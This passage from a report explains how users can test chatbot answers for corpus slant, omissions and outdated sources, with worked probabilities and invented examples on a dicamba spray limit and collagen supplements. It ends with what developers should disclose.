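A user can check for slant by asking for the best evidence against the answer, with sources, and for the name of an organisation that disagrees. A chatbot with a broad corpus should be able to name studies and give specific objections, but one built on a slanted corpus may give only vague or weak objections because the documents containing better ones are missing.

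How a user challenges an answer seems to matter. *Unanimously Wrong* tested several ways of challenging unanimous answers. Instructing the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers on one exam. Searching for evidence against the answer and putting it in the input led the model to abandon 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. A user would therefore do better to find an opposing guideline, paste it in and ask the chatbot to respond to it.

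When the evidence changes a unanimous answer, the original answer was wrong about half the time. Taking the middle of each range, about 18 of 100 unanimous answers are wrong, and the evidence changes 3.6 of them, along with about 3.6 of the 82 right ones. Because half is much higher than the 18% error rate for all unanimous answers, a change is a good reason to look further, but the new answer could be the mistake.

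These experiments used exam questions with one right answer, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a slanted corpus, so any benefit against slant is inferred. The method also works badly where the evidence favours one side. A chatbot asked for the strongest case against a routine vaccine may produce a list of weak arguments, which a reader could take as a sign that experts are divided.

### Asking what is missing

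Omissions are common and hard to notice, so a user can ask the chatbot who should not follow its advice, which facts about the user would change it, and which signs mean the user should stop or get help. For example, a woman with gallstones who mentioned only a stomach ache might then learn that it matters whether the pain follows fatty meals, and add that fact.

Some doctors already do something similar. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* reports interviews with American and Dutch physicians, some of whom describe challenging the chatbot with further questions before using an answer. Interviews can show that doctors can do this in practice, but not how many errors it catches. The closest test is in NOHARM, where asking for complete recommendations helped the general models but not the clinical tools. That request came with the original question, so a follow-up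 might work differently.

Asking a chatbot for a missing warning can only work if the warning is in its corpus or its base model learned it. A model fine-tuned on answers without warnings may still know the warning but have learned to leave it out, so asking should help more in that case. The reply may be a long list in which an important warning is hard to find, so it helps to ask which item is the most dangerous to ignore and then open the source for that one.

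### Comparing with a source outside the corpus

The only direct way to catch an error in the corpus is to check the answer against an independent source. For a pesticide, this could be the current official label; for a medical question, it could be a national guideline, a pharmacist or a doctor. A second chatbot can also help, but less so if it uses the same sources as the first.

Suppose two tools are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If they then happen to give the same wrong answer a fifth of the time, they agree on a wrong answer in 0.2% of cases and on the right one in 81%. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong is

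0.2 / (81 + 0.2) ≈ 0.25%

Now suppose that 8 of each tool's 10 percentage points of error come from false statements in sources that both use. They give the same wrong answer to all of those questions. If the other errors are independent, as before, the tools agree on the right answer 88% of the time, and the chance that an agreed answer is wrong is

8 / (88 + 8) ≈ 8.3%

| | Both right | Same wrong answer | Different answers |
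|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 81.0% | 0.2% | 18.8% |
| Mostly shared errors | 88.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

The tools with shared sources agree more often, so they would seem more dependable to a user, but when they agree they are wrong almost as often as a single tool, which has a 10% error rate. These figures are invented, and the real overlap for any two products is unknown. Peng and Feng note that there is little direct evidence on how far different health chatbots depend on the same sources.

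Some findings suggest that a different model is worth consulting. Tan and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated an error. But these models answered general-knowledge questions from memory. Two chatbots that search the web could find the same false page, and Seo and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to cite the same kinds of source. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* advises caution when using chatbots to verify claims, particularly about politics.

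In the Australian test, most of the wrong answers that were traced to a source were real rules that no longer applied or applied somewhere else. A second model trained on similar text could easily repeat an old rule. All the models improved when they searched the web, reaching between 84% and 95% accuracy, even on questions where the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign. A chatbot with web search is therefore a sensible second opinion for a user whose chatbot works from memory, but reading the current official rule is a better check.

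This check also has limits. A product's label won't help a farmer choose between products. Experts can be out of date too, or may have learned from the same textbook the developer put in the corpus.

### A herbicide dose and a supplement claim

The following two cases are invented, and the results in the table are predictions based on the reasoning above. In the first, a farmer with dicamba-tolerant soybeans asks how much of the weedkiller he may spray over them in a year. The chatbot answers 2.0 pounds per acre and links to the old label, although the limit has been 1.0 since February 2026. In the second, a chatbot built on a supplement seller's material recommends collagen for dull skin. Each of its statements is true and cited, but the seller has left out the less favourable trials.

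| Check | Old dicamba limit | Slanted collagen advice |
|---|---|---|
| Open the source | Supports the figure; only the date gives it away | Supports the claim; the publisher may be a seller |
| Ask again | Probably the same figure | Probably the same recommendation |
| Known answers | A question about the 2026 change could expose the old label | Little help, since the single facts are right |
| Contrary evidence | Helps if the user pastes in the new rule | Could reveal trials that found no benefit |
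| What is missing | Could bring up state rules and drift | Could bring up allergies, cost and other causes |
| Outside source | The current label gives 1.0 | A pharmacist or independent review can weigh all the trials |

For the farmer, the quickest safe course is to skip most of the checks and read the current label. The container in his shed may be old and show an outdated limit, so he needs the version now in force from the EPA or his state's Extension service. He should also check that the label lists his crop, which would probably have saved the sesame in Chuzhou.

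The collagen buyer has no such document to read. Her best question is probably whether any trials without manufacturer funding found a benefit, since sponsored studies reach favourable conclusions more often. If the chatbot can't name one, either there are none or its corpus leaves them out, and she needs an outside source to find out which. She loses little by waiting, but someone thinking of replacing a prescribed medicine with a supplement should ask a doctor before asking the chatbot anything more.

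### What developers need to disclose

Users can't make several of these checks unless developers tell them more than most do now. To open the source, a user needs a link from each important claim to the passage that supports it, not just a list of documents at the end. Peng and Feng add that users must be able to follow the evidence with reasonable effort. Most patients can't do that when the link leads to a paywalled article in technical language. A freely available summary or a quotation with its surrounding sentences would help.

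Each document also needs a date, and so does the collection. A careful farmer could see from the date on the old dicamba label that it came before the new rules, and from the date of the collection's last update whether the developer could have included them. Peng and Feng also want systems to record what changed in a corrected answer and why. Without that record, someone who saved last year's answer can't tell that the developer has since fixed it.

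Exclusions are harder to disclose, because developers can't list every document they left out. But they can publish the rule they used, such as "only labels from this manufacturer" or "no studies of alternative medicine", and the subjects the corpus doesn't cover. A user would then know which contrary evidence to look for elsewhere and which questions the chatbot should decline.

A chatbot should disclose its owner, its advertisers and any payments from the organisations whose documents it uses. For a health claim, it should also show who paid for the studies it cites. Funding doesn't make a study wrong, but knowing who paid helps the reader see where an independent second source would be most useful.

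Finally, users need the name and version of the base model. Without them, a doctor who compares two medical chatbots can't tell whether both run on the same model. If they do, they may share errors the model learned in pretraining, even if their document collections don't overlap.
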